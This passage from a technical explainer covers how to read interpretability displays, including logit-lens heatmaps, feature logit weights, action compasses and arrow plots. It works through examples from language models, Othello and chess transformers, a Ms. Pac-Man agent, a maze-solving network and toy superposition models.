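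The same post shows that even the positive end can mislead if the list is short. The top ten outputs of one feature are all two-letter capitalised tokens that begin with a space, but a histogram of all its weights shows that it raises tokens in capitals generally. Another feature's list has no obvious theme until the tokens are split by whether they begin with a space. The feature raises the thousands of tokens that don't.

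The direction-word feature comes from the input to block 10 of GPT-2 small, whose blocks are numbered 0 to 11. Blocks 10 and 11 still run after it, and the list covers only the feature's direct effect on the outputs, not its effect through those blocks. Liu and Deng tested how well such lists predict a feature's effect when later layers run. They selected features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, on average about a quarter of features in the Gemma-2 models and a fifth in Llama-3.1-8B. They then removed each feature on the text that activated it most and measured the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a feature with a similar vector length but no coherent list, at the same position in the same text.

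Removing the coherent feature changed the logit more than removing the comparison feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for coherent features and at most 0.13 for comparison features. In Gemma-2-9B, the median change for coherent features was largest in the latest layer tested. This is good evidence that the feature affects its top token. But the test measured only the size of each change, so it doesn't show that the feature moved the token's logit in the predicted direction.

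### Actions in a gridworld

When a network chooses between a few actions, its list of outputs is short enough to read in full. Decision transformers, for example, learn from recorded games to predict the next action, given what the player sees and a target reward. One small decision transformer, with one layer and 128 dimensions, moves through a grid towards a goal while avoiding walls and moving obstacles. It can go forward, turn left or turn right. Its developers removed layer normalisation, so there is no s and the contributions add up exactly.

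A feature's contribution can be read using preference directions, which are differences between two actions' columns in the output matrix. The dot product of the contribution with the forward column minus the right column measures how much it favours going forward over turning right. This ignores the third action, left, but loses little information because the left and right logits rise and fall together in this network.

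The network receives each square as code numbers for its object and colour. For the square directly ahead, the embedding adds 0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code to the preference for forward over right:

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The embedding alone turns the player away from walls and, more weakly, towards the goal. It has almost no effect around obstacles, partly because the arbitrary codes make an obstacle look like three quarters of a goal. Yet the network does avoid obstacles when the target reward is high, which a reading of the embedding alone would have missed. When the developers replaced the output of one of the two attention heads with its average, the player walked into obstacles.

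MemoryDT is a larger decision transformer with three layers, 256 dimensions, layer normalisation and seven possible actions. Its agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor, and should turn towards the matching object at the end. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* multiplies each neuron's output weights by the column for each action. More neurons align strongly with left, right and forward in later layers than in earlier ones, so direct readings are more informative near the output.

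The follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, finds a direction in the embeddings that separates "the first object was a key" from "the first object was a ball". The correct turn depends on both the first object and which side the key is on at the end. A direct effect has a fixed sign, so if "key" favoured left directly, it would do so in both layouts and be wrong in one of them. The feature therefore has to work through later layers, which can combine it with the layout.

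The experiments fit this. Reversing the feature often reversed the preference between left and right, but not in one layout when the target reward was high. As the feature grew, the logit difference changed roughly linearly in some situations and followed an S-shaped curve in others.

### When the input label points the wrong way

Most automatic labels for features are based on the inputs that activate them, which can miss how a feature affects the outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition but raises the logits of words related to war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

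They also compared labels by amplifying a feature and asking a language model to use the label to pick out the resulting text from three sets, two of which came from other features. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the model picked the right set 49.2% of the time with labels based on inputs and 56.5% with labels based on logit weights. But labels based on inputs were better for predicting what activates a feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best labels overall.

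Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) makes a related distinction between features that respond to a concept in the input and "motor" features, whose top outputs name the concept. Reducing a "say smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model draw a frowning face instead of a smiling one. In these informal experiments, motor features were more effective for steering the model.

In the business example, the label based on the feature's inputs is only incomplete, but such a label can suggest the opposite of a feature's real effect, as it does for one feature in OthelloGPT-small. This three-layer network has 600,000 parameters and predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6×6 board with 99.3% accuracy. Its developer decomposed each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input.

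One feature of the last MLP is active on boards where A1, a corner square, is a legal move, yet it lowers the logit for A1. Its decoder vector points almost exactly away from A1's column in the output matrix, with a cosine similarity below −0.95. No later layer can reverse this, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow. The obvious label, "A1 is legal", would wrongly suggest that the feature raises the logit. The developer found similar features for other squares. Since the network still predicts legal moves almost perfectly, other contributions must outweigh them.

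It is less clear why a network would learn this. The feature is inactive when the network predicts the last move of the game, and the developer suspects that it serves to even out the probabilities when there are many legal moves. Lowering the logits of all legal moves by the same amount would not do this, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The feature would have to lower some legal moves more than others, especially those that the rest of the network had raised too far. The developer inferred the feature's role from weights and activation statistics and did not test this explanation by removing the feature.

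## Heatmaps of output effects

The logit weights of one feature form a list, and the lists of several features form a table. A heatmap is a table with coloured cells. For the coin network, it could have one row per feature, one column per move and a stronger colour for a larger contribution. Heatmaps that look alike can mean different things, because the rows and columns may instead be layers, token positions or the squares of a board, and the colour may be a probability, a rank or the change after an experiment.

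### Layers by token positions

A logit-lens display usually has one cell for each layer and token position. PatchLens, the November 2026 browser tool from Lincroft and colleagues, gives each token of the prompt a row and each layer a column. Each cell shows the lens's most probable token, with darker shading for higher probability. The last cell of the last row shows the model's prediction for the token after the prompt.

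Each row of the heatmap represents one token and ends in the model's prediction for the token after it. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", only the last row ends in a prediction for the missing city. "Colosseum" takes up four rows because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits it into four tokens. Each cell depends only on earlier layers at its own and preceding positions, and PatchLens highlights this region when the user clicks a cell.

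*Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the same kind of grid to a model that takes images as well as text. It samples five visual tokens, which represent pieces of the image, from each of three objects. The tokens on a plate gave uninformative words in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. "Hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" followed later. The visual tokens cannot attend to the question, so these readings are the same whatever the question is.

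### What one token and one number leave out

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell at "Tower" in layer 20 shows "France". "Paris" is third in the full ranking, so the grid doesn't show it. But when Lincroft and colleagues copied that cell's vector into the Colosseum prompt, at the same layer and the last token of "Colosseum", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

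The vector therefore contained enough information to produce "Paris", although its cell showed a country. The third-ranked "Paris" may not be the reason, because copying moves the whole vector, which may also identify the Eiffel Tower, and later layers could derive the city from that. PatchLens lists the ten highest-ranked tokens when the user clicks a cell, which recovers some of what the grid leaves out.

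The number in each cell is usually a probability, a rank or an entropy. *LLM Microscope* (2025) points out that a token with a probability of only 0.01 can be the most likely one if the context is ambiguous. Rank doesn't show how far one token is ahead of the next, and a token can rise in rank only because others fall.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(sum of P(i) × ln P(i) over all outputs i)

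An entropy heatmap doesn't show which output leads. On a coin board, the coin network's lens readings have entropies of 0.83, 0.65 and 0.76 at its three depths. The last two are similar, although the leading move changes from up to left. Sandmann and colleagues found a larger case of this in Leela. The entropy of its move probabilities stayed about constant across layers, so an entropy heatmap would have looked nearly uniform, but the order of the moves was almost unrelated to the final order until the last few layers.

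Colours in early layers are particularly easy to misread. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens gives common tokens far less probability in early layers than they receive at the output. A pale early cell may therefore reflect a poor fit between the lens and that layer.

The prompt can also cause problems. If it ends at a sentence boundary, the top token is likely to be punctuation. If the answer spans several tokens, the cell shows only part of it. A trailing space can completely change the prediction.

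People also need to learn to read these grids. In the workshop before PatchLens, ten of the 13 philosophy students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to relate the cells to the residual stream. PatchLens now draws arrows between cells to show the stream. In a later trial with 61 non-experts, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 out of 13 on a knowledge test, against 8.66 for users of Transformer Explainer, a tool for teaching the architecture. The difference was too uncertain to tell which group learned more. However, 21 of 32 PatchLens users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

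### Features by outputs, and how scaling changes them

A feature-by-output heatmap can show either logit weights or the direct effects on a particular input. Here are the coin network's direct effects, with the embedding as a third row. Each cell lists left, up and right:

| Contribution | Coin board | Row mean subtracted | Then each row divided by its largest size | Average over boards, one in ten with a coin, row mean subtracted |
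|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0.2, −0.2 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0.92, −0.92 |
| Coin feature | 0, 2.4, 1.2 | −1.2, 1.2, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.12, 0.12, 0 |
| Go-left feature | 2.4, −1.2, −1.2 | 2.4, −1.2, −1.2 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.24, −0.12, −0.12 |

Subtracting the row mean doesn't affect the probabilities, but it turns the coin feature's blank cell for left clearly negative.

Dividing each row by its largest value makes it easier to see which moves have the highest values in that row, but it hides differences in size between rows. The embedding's cells now look as strong as the coin feature's, although its effects are six times smaller.

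The colour scale can mislead even if the numbers stay the same. If the scale runs from the smallest value on the coin board, −1.2, to the largest, 2.4, and white marks the midpoint, then white means 0.6. The embedding's positive effect of 0.4 on left therefore gets a faint negative colour. A scale from −2.4 to 2.4 puts white at zero. Cutting the scale off at −1 and 1 would make 1.2 and 2.4 look the same.

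The last column uses different examples. The coin and go-left features are inactive on nine boards out of ten, so their average effects are small. The embedding also has a larger effect on empty boards, where the normalisation divides by 1 instead of 5. A heatmap of these averages would make it look as if the embedding produces nearly all of the output, which is wrong for exactly the boards where the network goes left.

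When the vocabulary is large, whoever makes the heatmap has to choose which columns to show. If they choose the top outputs of each feature, every feature will have some bright cells by construction, so bright cells are not evidence that the features are meaningful. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Visualizing Weights* when showing connections between neurons in an image classifier. They usually displayed the largest weights and said they didn't know how much the many small ones mattered.

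Adding up effects can hide them. Some neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier neuron can excite such a detector when the fine texture is on one side and inhibit it when the fine texture is on the other. Multiplying the weights through the layers between them adds these two effects together, so they cancel and the heatmap is almost blank.

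### Outputs on a game board

A move in Othello is a single square, so the heatmap can be drawn on a board. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves from earlier ones, and found features such as "b-3 is legal" that directly raise the logit of their own square. Such a feature would appear on the board as one bright square, and the A1 feature in OthelloGPT-small would appear as a dark one.

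One board can also show several quantities. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) highlights the five squares with the highest predicted probabilities, then shades the three squares whose embeddings are most similar to that of the most probable square. The shading does not indicate how probable those three moves are. When more than five moves are legal, highlighting only five squares leaves some of them out.

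The squares in a heatmap can represent inputs instead of outputs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) measures how much each square's contents matter to the move that Othello-GPT ranks highest. It first trains a probe to read the state of every square from the activations. It then edits the activations so that the probe reports a different state for one square, and runs the rest of the network. The square's value is the move's original probability minus its new probability. In a model trained on artificial games, the squares with high values were the ones that made the move legal. A model trained on championship games also depended on many other squares.

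These maps show each square's value minus the mean of the whole board, with red for high values and blue for low ones. Unlike centring logits, this can mislead, because an original value of zero means that changing the square made no difference. Suppose four squares have a value of 0.8 and the other 60 have zero. The mean is 0.05, so those 60 squares become −0.05 and appear faintly blue, as if their contents counted against the move.

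### Chess moves in Maia-3

A chess move has a starting square and a destination, so one board can't show every move at once. Maia-3, a 2026 transformer that imitates human players of a chosen Elo rating, gives a logit to each of 4,352 possible moves. It computes one vector for the starting square and another for the destination, and the move's logit is their dot product.

*Fork around and find out part 1* (Litman, 2026) applies the logit lens to the smallest Maia-3, which has eight blocks and 5 million parameters. It takes readings at the input embedding, after the attention and MLP steps of each block, and at the final output, for a total of 18 depths. The subject is a knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, so the opponent has to save the king and loses the queen.

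Litman collected 500 such forks from human games and plotted the average logit of the forking move at each depth. Averaging can make sudden jumps at different depths look like one smooth rise, so Litman also recorded where each fork's logit first passed 2.5, a threshold the post calls somewhat arbitrary. About 92% of the forking moves first passed it just after the attention step of block 5, compared with about 18% of the second-best moves.

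Is a fork more than its two threats? Litman, in *Fork around and find out part 2*, tested this by editing the board. Without the queen, the same knight move only gives check. With the king moved elsewhere, it only attacks the queen. With both changes, it does neither. The test adds and subtracts the four logits:

interaction = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

The last term adds back the logit the knight move has without a threat, because subtracting both single-threat logits removes it twice. If the logits were 1 with neither threat, 4 with only the check and 3 with only the queen attack, a purely additive fork would have a logit of 6.

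The interaction was near zero at most depths and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concluded that the fork is mostly the sum of its parts. That seems fair for the middle of the network, but readings before block 5 are weak evidence because few forks have a high logit by then. The interaction of 1.5 at the output is sizable, since it multiplies the odds of the fork against any fixed alternative by about 4.5. The test also compares raw logits from four different boards without centring them, so a shift shared by every move on one board would distort the result.

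Litman then removed attention heads one at a time. Removing head 5 of block 5 lowered the fork's logit by about 2.9 on average and dropped the fork from first place in 62 of 100 positions. No other head in that block changed the logit by more than 0.14. A heatmap of all the heads had one dominant cell, and the head it represented looked like a fork detector.

Results from a different set of examples contradicted this interpretation. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, removing the same head changed the logit by only 0.10 on average across 250 pawn forks. Removing it raised the logits of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78 and lowered those of good knight moves by 0.30 to 0.67. Litman now describes the head as a "knight move auditor" that mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Each cell in these heatmaps shows the logit without the head minus the logit with it, so a positive value means the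 head normally suppresses the move.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used the 23-million-parameter version to see what changes with the Elo setting. The heatmaps show Elo from 700 to 2500 on one axis and heads, grouped by layer, on the other. Brightness shows the average absolute logit change after removing a head, so supporting and suppressing heads look the same.

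As Elo rose, the bright cells shifted to later layers. The average layer, weighted by these effects, rose by 0.88 for knight forks and by just over 0.5 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. Litman had predicted in the first post that tactics would appear earlier with more skill. The logit lens also showed a shift to later layers, with forks reaching 75% of their final logit later at higher Elo. Litman used the logit rather than the rank because a rank also changes when the network suppresses other moves. But the lens can detect a fork only along directions that the move output reads.

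Head 8 of layer 2 contributes between 0.5 and 0.75 logits at every Elo, but the total effect of all the heads grows with Elo, so its share shrinks. If each Elo column were normalised to the same total, the head would seem to weaken even though its own effect barely changes.

The paper also suggests that a knight fork may be more than the sum of its parts, since its average layer rises by 0.86, compared with 0.40 for check only and 0.34 for the queen attack. This is weaker evidence than the logit test because an average layer is a ratio of sums, and ratios need not add up even if the logits do.

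### Pixel images from bilinear layers

For small image classifiers, a heatmap can show which patterns of pixels raise or lower a class's logit. This is hard to work out from the weights of an ordinary MLP, because its nonlinear step treats every hidden unit differently depending on the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a layer without that step. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input x:

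g_a(x) = (w_a · x) × (v_a · x)

If unit a has weight u_a for a given class, the class's logit is the sum of u_a × g_a(x) over all units. Multiplying this out gives a weight for every pair of inputs. These weights form a square matrix Q, and the logit is xᵀQx. Only the symmetric part of Q affects the logit, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product.

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i of length one, each with a real eigenvalue λ_i. In terms of these, the logit is

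logit = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern, and its term depends on how strongly the input matches that pattern. For example, a classifier with two pixels and one hidden unit might have the logit x₁ × x₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½. For the image (3, 1), the terms are ½ × 8 = 4 and −½ × 2 = −1, which add up to the logit, 3. The logit is high when both pixels are bright, and the second term lowers it when they differ.

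The classifiers in the paper take 784 pixels, embed them linearly in 512 dimensions, and apply one bilinear layer and an output matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the embedding weights gives one number per pixel, shown in the heatmaps as blue if positive and red if negative. Swapping blue and red changes nothing, because the input's match with the eigenvector is squared. An input matches strongly if it covers the blue areas or the red areas, but not both. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a strong match raises or lowers the logit.

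On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the top patterns for the digit 5 include its horizontal top stroke at two positions and its lower part. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the top patterns follow edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Models trained from different random starts had similar top patterns, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. A few patterns per digit were enough to reach nearly full accuracy.

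In another test, Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or that image's negative. They then decomposed the logit for true minus the logit for false. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector matched the target image. Because the correct answer was known in advance, this match is stronger evidence than a picture that just looks like a digit.

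Negative patterns can decide which digit the classifier picks. For one badly drawn 5, the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 contributed about equally. The classifier correctly chose 5 because the negative patterns lowered its score the least, so a reader shown only each digit's top positive pattern would have missed the reason.

Speckles in a heatmap can also reflect pixels that the model uses. Models trained without noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image, and Pearce and colleagues used this weakness to build masks of edge pixels by hand that caused misclassifications. Adding noise to the training images produced more digit-like patterns. Accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% with moderate noise and 97.2% with the most noise.

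The full sum is exact, but a single pattern may not correspond to a single concept, especially because eigenvectors must be perpendicular. In deeper networks, the inputs to a late layer are no longer pixels, so the patterns must be interpreted differently. For language models, Pearce and colleagues used SAE features instead.

### Settings for each question

| Question | What to display | Colour |
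|---|---|---|
| Which output leads at each layer? | Layer by token position, with the top token | Probability, with the ranked list to hand |
| When does a particular answer take the lead? | Layer by token position | The answer's logit minus its main rival's |
| How spread out are the predictions? | Layer by token position | Entropy, on one scale from zero |
| Which outputs does each feature favour? | Feature by output, using logit weights | Row mean subtracted, each row scaled separately |
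| Which feature has the largest direct effect on this input? | Feature by output, using direct effects | Row mean subtracted, one scale with white at zero |
| Which Othello moves does a feature favour? | One board per feature | Mean over legal moves subtracted |
| Which squares does a move depend on? | One board per move | Change in probability, no mean subtracted |
| Which heads support or suppress a move? | Layer by head, one heatmap per type of move | Signed change in the logit after removal |
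| Which pixel patterns affect a class? | Positive and negative eigenvectors | White at zero, with the eigenvalue beside each image |

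## Compass plots of actions and of feature directions

The coin network's moves are directions, so a plot of a feature's effects can place each move where it points, with left at the west, up at the north and right at the east. "Compass plot" is a convenient description of such a picture, but it isn't the standard name of an interpretability method. The term has a more general meaning in plotting software. MATLAB's *compassplot* function draws arrows from the centre of a circle, using one number for each arrow's angle and another for its length, as in a chart of wind directions and speeds.

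A compass plot of features can be either an action compass or an arrow plot. An action compass gives each action a bearing and colours or scales that action's spoke by a feature's effect on it. An arrow plot draws features as arrows in a two-dimensional hidden space. The two plots point in different directions for the coin network's go-left feature. Its direct effects on a coin board are 2.4 for left and −1.2 for both up and right, so the only positive spoke on its action compass points west. Its direction in the hidden space is (1, −1), so its arrow points to the lower right.

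The game determines the bearings on an action compass, so rotating the plot would make it wrong. On an arrow plot, the bearings depend on an arbitrary choice of hidden coordinates, so only the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them are meaningful.

### Nine joystick positions in Ms. Pac-Man

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2024) drew action compasses for a small network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player moves through a maze, scoring points and avoiding ghosts. The network has fewer than 880,000 parameters. It receives only the current screen and chooses one of nine joystick positions: the four straight directions, the four diagonals and the centre.

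The player is a deep Q-network, so each of its nine outputs estimates the future reward after a different action. It takes the action with the highest estimate. The network has no softmax, but the choice still depends only on how the outputs compare.

After training the network on 20,000 games, DuPlessie let it play 20,000 more and trained an SAE on the activations of a layer with 512 neurons. The SAE has 2,048 features and keeps only the 50 largest activations on each frame, which sets the sparsity directly and avoids the penalty that shrinks activations. About 80% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a test of 1,000 games.

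DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained 24 such players, each with an SAE of the same size. The players' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and 70–85% of the SAE features were dead. Each paper describes two features in detail:

| Feature | Active on | Typical situation | Effect on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
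| 55 (first paper) | 1.05% of frames | Moving left along the bottom of the screen | For moving up or carrying on left, against turning back |
| 1410 (first paper) | 2.39% | Losing the last life, anywhere on the screen | For up and right |
| 748 (second paper) | 7.97% | Leaving the bottom-right corner after taking a power-up | For various upward and leftward directions, against down and right |
| 63 (second paper), more common case | 0.56% for both cases | Heading for the power-up in the top-right corner | For up and right |
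| 63, less common case | | A ghost that the player can eat is in the upper right | For right, against left and weakly against up |

The two papers use opposite colour keys. In the first paper, blue marks the actions that a feature encourages. In the second, blue marks the actions that the feature discourages, which are those the network values more highly once DuPlessie removes the feature. For feature 748, these include down and right, so a reader who applied the first paper's key would wrongly conclude that the feature sends the player back into the corner it has just left. The slide presentation *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) uses the first paper's key, with red for the directions that a feature discourages.

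### Pushing the joystick into a wall

The compasses show how a feature affects joystick pushes, which do not always match the player's movements. If the player pushes towards a wall, the game ignores the new direction and the player carries on as before. For example, feature 55 slightly favours pushing down, although it is active when the player is already at the bottom of the screen. The maze does not allow a downward move there, so the player continues left.

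Feature 748 raises a similar problem. When the player is moving left along the bottom row, out of the corner, pushing down and pushing left have the same immediate result, yet the feature counts against one and may count in favour of the other. To find out which movement a feature favours, an analyst would have to group the nine pushes by their result in that position and compare the best push in each group.

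Pushes with the same immediate result can lead to different moves later. The network chooses only on every fifth frame, and a quarter of the time the game repeats the previous choice. A push up in a horizontal corridor has no immediate effect, but it can make the player turn up if they reach an opening before the network chooses again. DuPlessie points out that this gives the network a reason to choose between otherwise equivalent pushes.

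### A feature that seems useless

Feature 1410 is active when the player loses its last life. The game then shows an animation and ignores the joystick, so the feature's push up and to the right cannot affect the game. DuPlessie concludes that learning this feature gave the network no benefit.

That may be too strong, because a Q-network's training also penalises inaccurate estimates of future reward. No reward follows the loss of the last life, so a feature that recognises this moment could reduce the training error by lowering all nine estimates together. A compass that showed only each action's difference from the average would hide this shared change. Subtracting the average is harmless for a network that ends in a softmax, but in a Q-network it discards the estimate of how good the position is.

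When feature 55 is active, its compass describes only one of 50 contributions to the output, because the SAE keeps 50 features on every frame. Many of the other contributions may come from features with no clear interpretation. If about 410 of the SAE's 2,048 features are alive, the average live feature is active on about 12% of frames, far more often than feature 55, and DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

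Across the 24 players in the second paper, those with a moderate number of live features tended to score best, and a quadratic curve explained about a third of the variation in scores. DuPlessie's 2025 slides suggest that 400–550 features may be the "true" or "optimal" number for this game and size of network. The result is tentative because it is based on only 24 players, and it doesn't show whether the features' compass plots make sense.

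### One feature with two compasses

Feature 63 makes the up action more likely in one situation and slightly less likely in another. Whether a feature can do this depends on which layer the SAE is applied to. The network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers with 512, 512 and 9 outputs.

The first paper places its SAE on the "final layer, after all nonlinearities". The SAE takes 512 numbers, so this must mean the second 512-unit layer, just before the output weights, rather than the nine outputs. From there, a feature's effect on each action is its activation times a fixed number. This is the direct effect described in the earlier sections, without any normalisation. A stronger activation makes the whole compass more intense but doesn't change its pattern.

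The second paper's SAEs are on the "second-to-last layers". This could mean the same layer, if the nine outputs count as the last one, or the first 512-unit layer. If it is the first 512-unit layer, another set of weights and a ReLU come between the feature and the output weights, so the feature's effect can change from frame to frame.

DuPlessie attributes the two compasses to superposition, with two concepts sharing one feature. This explains why the feature is active in two kinds of situation, but not why its effects differ. A feature has only one decoder vector, so two concepts that share it also share its direct effect. A nonlinearity after the feature would explain the difference. The paper describes every layer as having a ReLU, which might include the output layer, but a ReLU there could only weaken or remove a feature's effect on an action, not reverse it.

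It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the second paper refers to the first layer of 512 neurons. The colours could also show differences from an average, or removing one feature could let another into the top 50. The choice of layer matters if an analyst multiplies a decoder vector by the output weights instead of running removal experiments. The multiplication would run for either layer, because both have 512 neurons, but the result for the first layer would be meaningless because the network has no skip connections.

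DuPlessie calls feature 63 a failure of the SAE and finds it puzzling, since the SAE had plenty of dead features that could have represented the second concept. The solution for the display is to draw one compass for each situation, as the paper does, because an average over all of the feature's frames would mostly reflect the more common case and could hide the change of sign.

### Adding the spokes into one arrow

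Reducing an action compass to a single arrow, by treating each effect as a push in its own direction and adding the pushes, can hide a feature's effect. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logits for north and south and nothing to those for east and west. The two pushes cancel, so the arrow has no length, as it would for a feature with no effect. But if the logits were equal before, the feature raises the probabilities of north and south from 0.25 to 0.44 each and lowers those of east and west to 0.06 each. Such a feature could mean "move along the vertical corridor", with other features determining whether the move is north or south.

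The sum can also point in a direction that matches no action. The go-left feature's effects of 2.4, −1.2 and −1.2 on left, up and right add up to an arrow of (−3.6, −1.2). This arrow points west and slightly south because the effect on up is negative, even though the coin network has no move down.

This arrow depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logits. Adding 1.2 to all three effects gives 3.6, 0 and 0, which makes the arrow point due west. When the actions are evenly spaced around the circle, as the eight joystick directions are, a constant added to all their effects cancels out. It doesn't cancel in the coin network, which has an up action but no down action.

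These arrows are still useful for showing behaviour across a whole maze. Researchers studying a network that steers a mouse through mazes drew one on every open square. Each arrow's horizontal component is the probability of right minus that of left, and its vertical component is the probability of up minus that of down. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for staying put give the arrow (0.6, −0.04), which points almost directly right.

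The researchers acknowledged that a single arrow leaves out some information. Five probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in four independent ways, but an arrow has only a length and an angle. A missing arrow may mean that the mouse will stay where it is, or that it is equally likely to go left and right. They found the arrows adequate for judging the mouse's behaviour by eye. Drawing a separate arrow for each action keeps the lost information but makes the picture more crowded.

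### A maze channel read as "the cheese is up"

The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the mouse got a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

To find out why, another researcher compared the network's activations on two mazes that differed by a single wall. The path to the cheese started upward in the first maze and rightward in the second. A channel in a convolutional layer applies the same detector at every position in the image. The activations of channel 121 in the last such layer added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. In random mazes with the cheese in its usual region, a total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up, so "the cheese is up" was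 a reasonable label for the channel.

The label failed when the cheese was elsewhere. The researcher selected positions where one branch led to the cheese, another led to the top-right corner, and channel 121 had a total above 30. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but going up usually did not lead to the cheese.

Channel 73 had the same role for moving right. These are the results for positions where its total was above 30:

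| Mazes | Mouse went right | Cheese was to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in its usual region | 98% | 98% |
| Cheese elsewhere | 98% | 33% |

In the second row, the branch to the right led to the top-right corner in most of the other cases. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher did not control for distance, and the branching point is closer to the cheese in familiar mazes. But the gap between 98% and 33% is large.

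"Go up" is therefore a better description of channel 121 than "the cheese is up". The researcher tested this by setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the change. Only the edited network succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original succeeded in 3.5%.

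An action compass for channel 121 would presumably have pointed up in both kinds of maze. This would have been correct, so the plot would not have revealed the mistake in the description of the channel's inputs. That description was accurate in the familiar mazes only because up and "towards the cheese" were the same direction there. An action compass can support a label such as "go up", but a label that mentions cheese needs tests with the cheese in different places.

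A single summed arrow would represent some of the other channels poorly. The researcher described channel 21 as "down or left", and adding those two effects gives an arrow pointing south-west, but the mouse cannot move diagonally. The mouse's direction also depends on many channels together. In one maze, setting 16 of the most important channels to zero changed the network's probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

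### Features and outputs as arrows

An arrow plot places vectors from the hidden space on a flat picture. For the coin network, it can include both the features and the columns of the output matrix, since both have two coordinates. The dot product of a feature's arrow and an output's arrow is the feature's logit weight for that output:

logit weight = length of feature × length of output column × cos(angle between them)

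A feature raises the output's logit if the angle is below 90°, has no direct effect at 90°, and lowers the logit above 90°. Length also matters, as it did for the "pass" move. The coin feature points in the same direction as the column for right, (0, 1), but it raises the logit for up more because the column for up, (1, 2), is longer.

The 2022 toy models of superposition are even better suited to arrow plots because each feature needs only one arrow. Their input x is a list of feature activations, each between 0 and 1 and usually 0. The network compresses the list into a shorter hidden vector, h = Wx, and then tries to recover it:

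output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that feature i adds to the hidden vector. Because the network reuses W for the output, this column also determines how strongly output i responds. Feature j's contribution to output i is therefore the dot product of arrows i and j.

### The pentagon

With five equally important features, two hidden dimensions and each feature active on 5% of inputs, Elhage and colleagues found that the arrows form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, and all the others are 144° apart. If every arrow has length one, a feature contributes cos 0° = 1 to its own output, cos 72° = 0.31 to each neighbour's and cos 144° = −0.81 to each of the other two. These numbers also form a heatmap, with one row for each active feature:

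| Active feature | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The arrow plot and the heatmap contain the same information, except that the heatmap leaves out the overall rotation. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change any dot product or any output. Elhage and colleagues therefore rotate their plots into a common position before comparing them.

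The ring of features is obvious on the arrow plot, but how clearly the heatmap shows it depends on the order of the rows and columns. Listing the features as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 would put the −0.81 cells next to the diagonal and make the neighbours hard to recognise. However, a heatmap works for any number of hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use heatmaps for networks with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions, where a flat arrow plot would not be exact.

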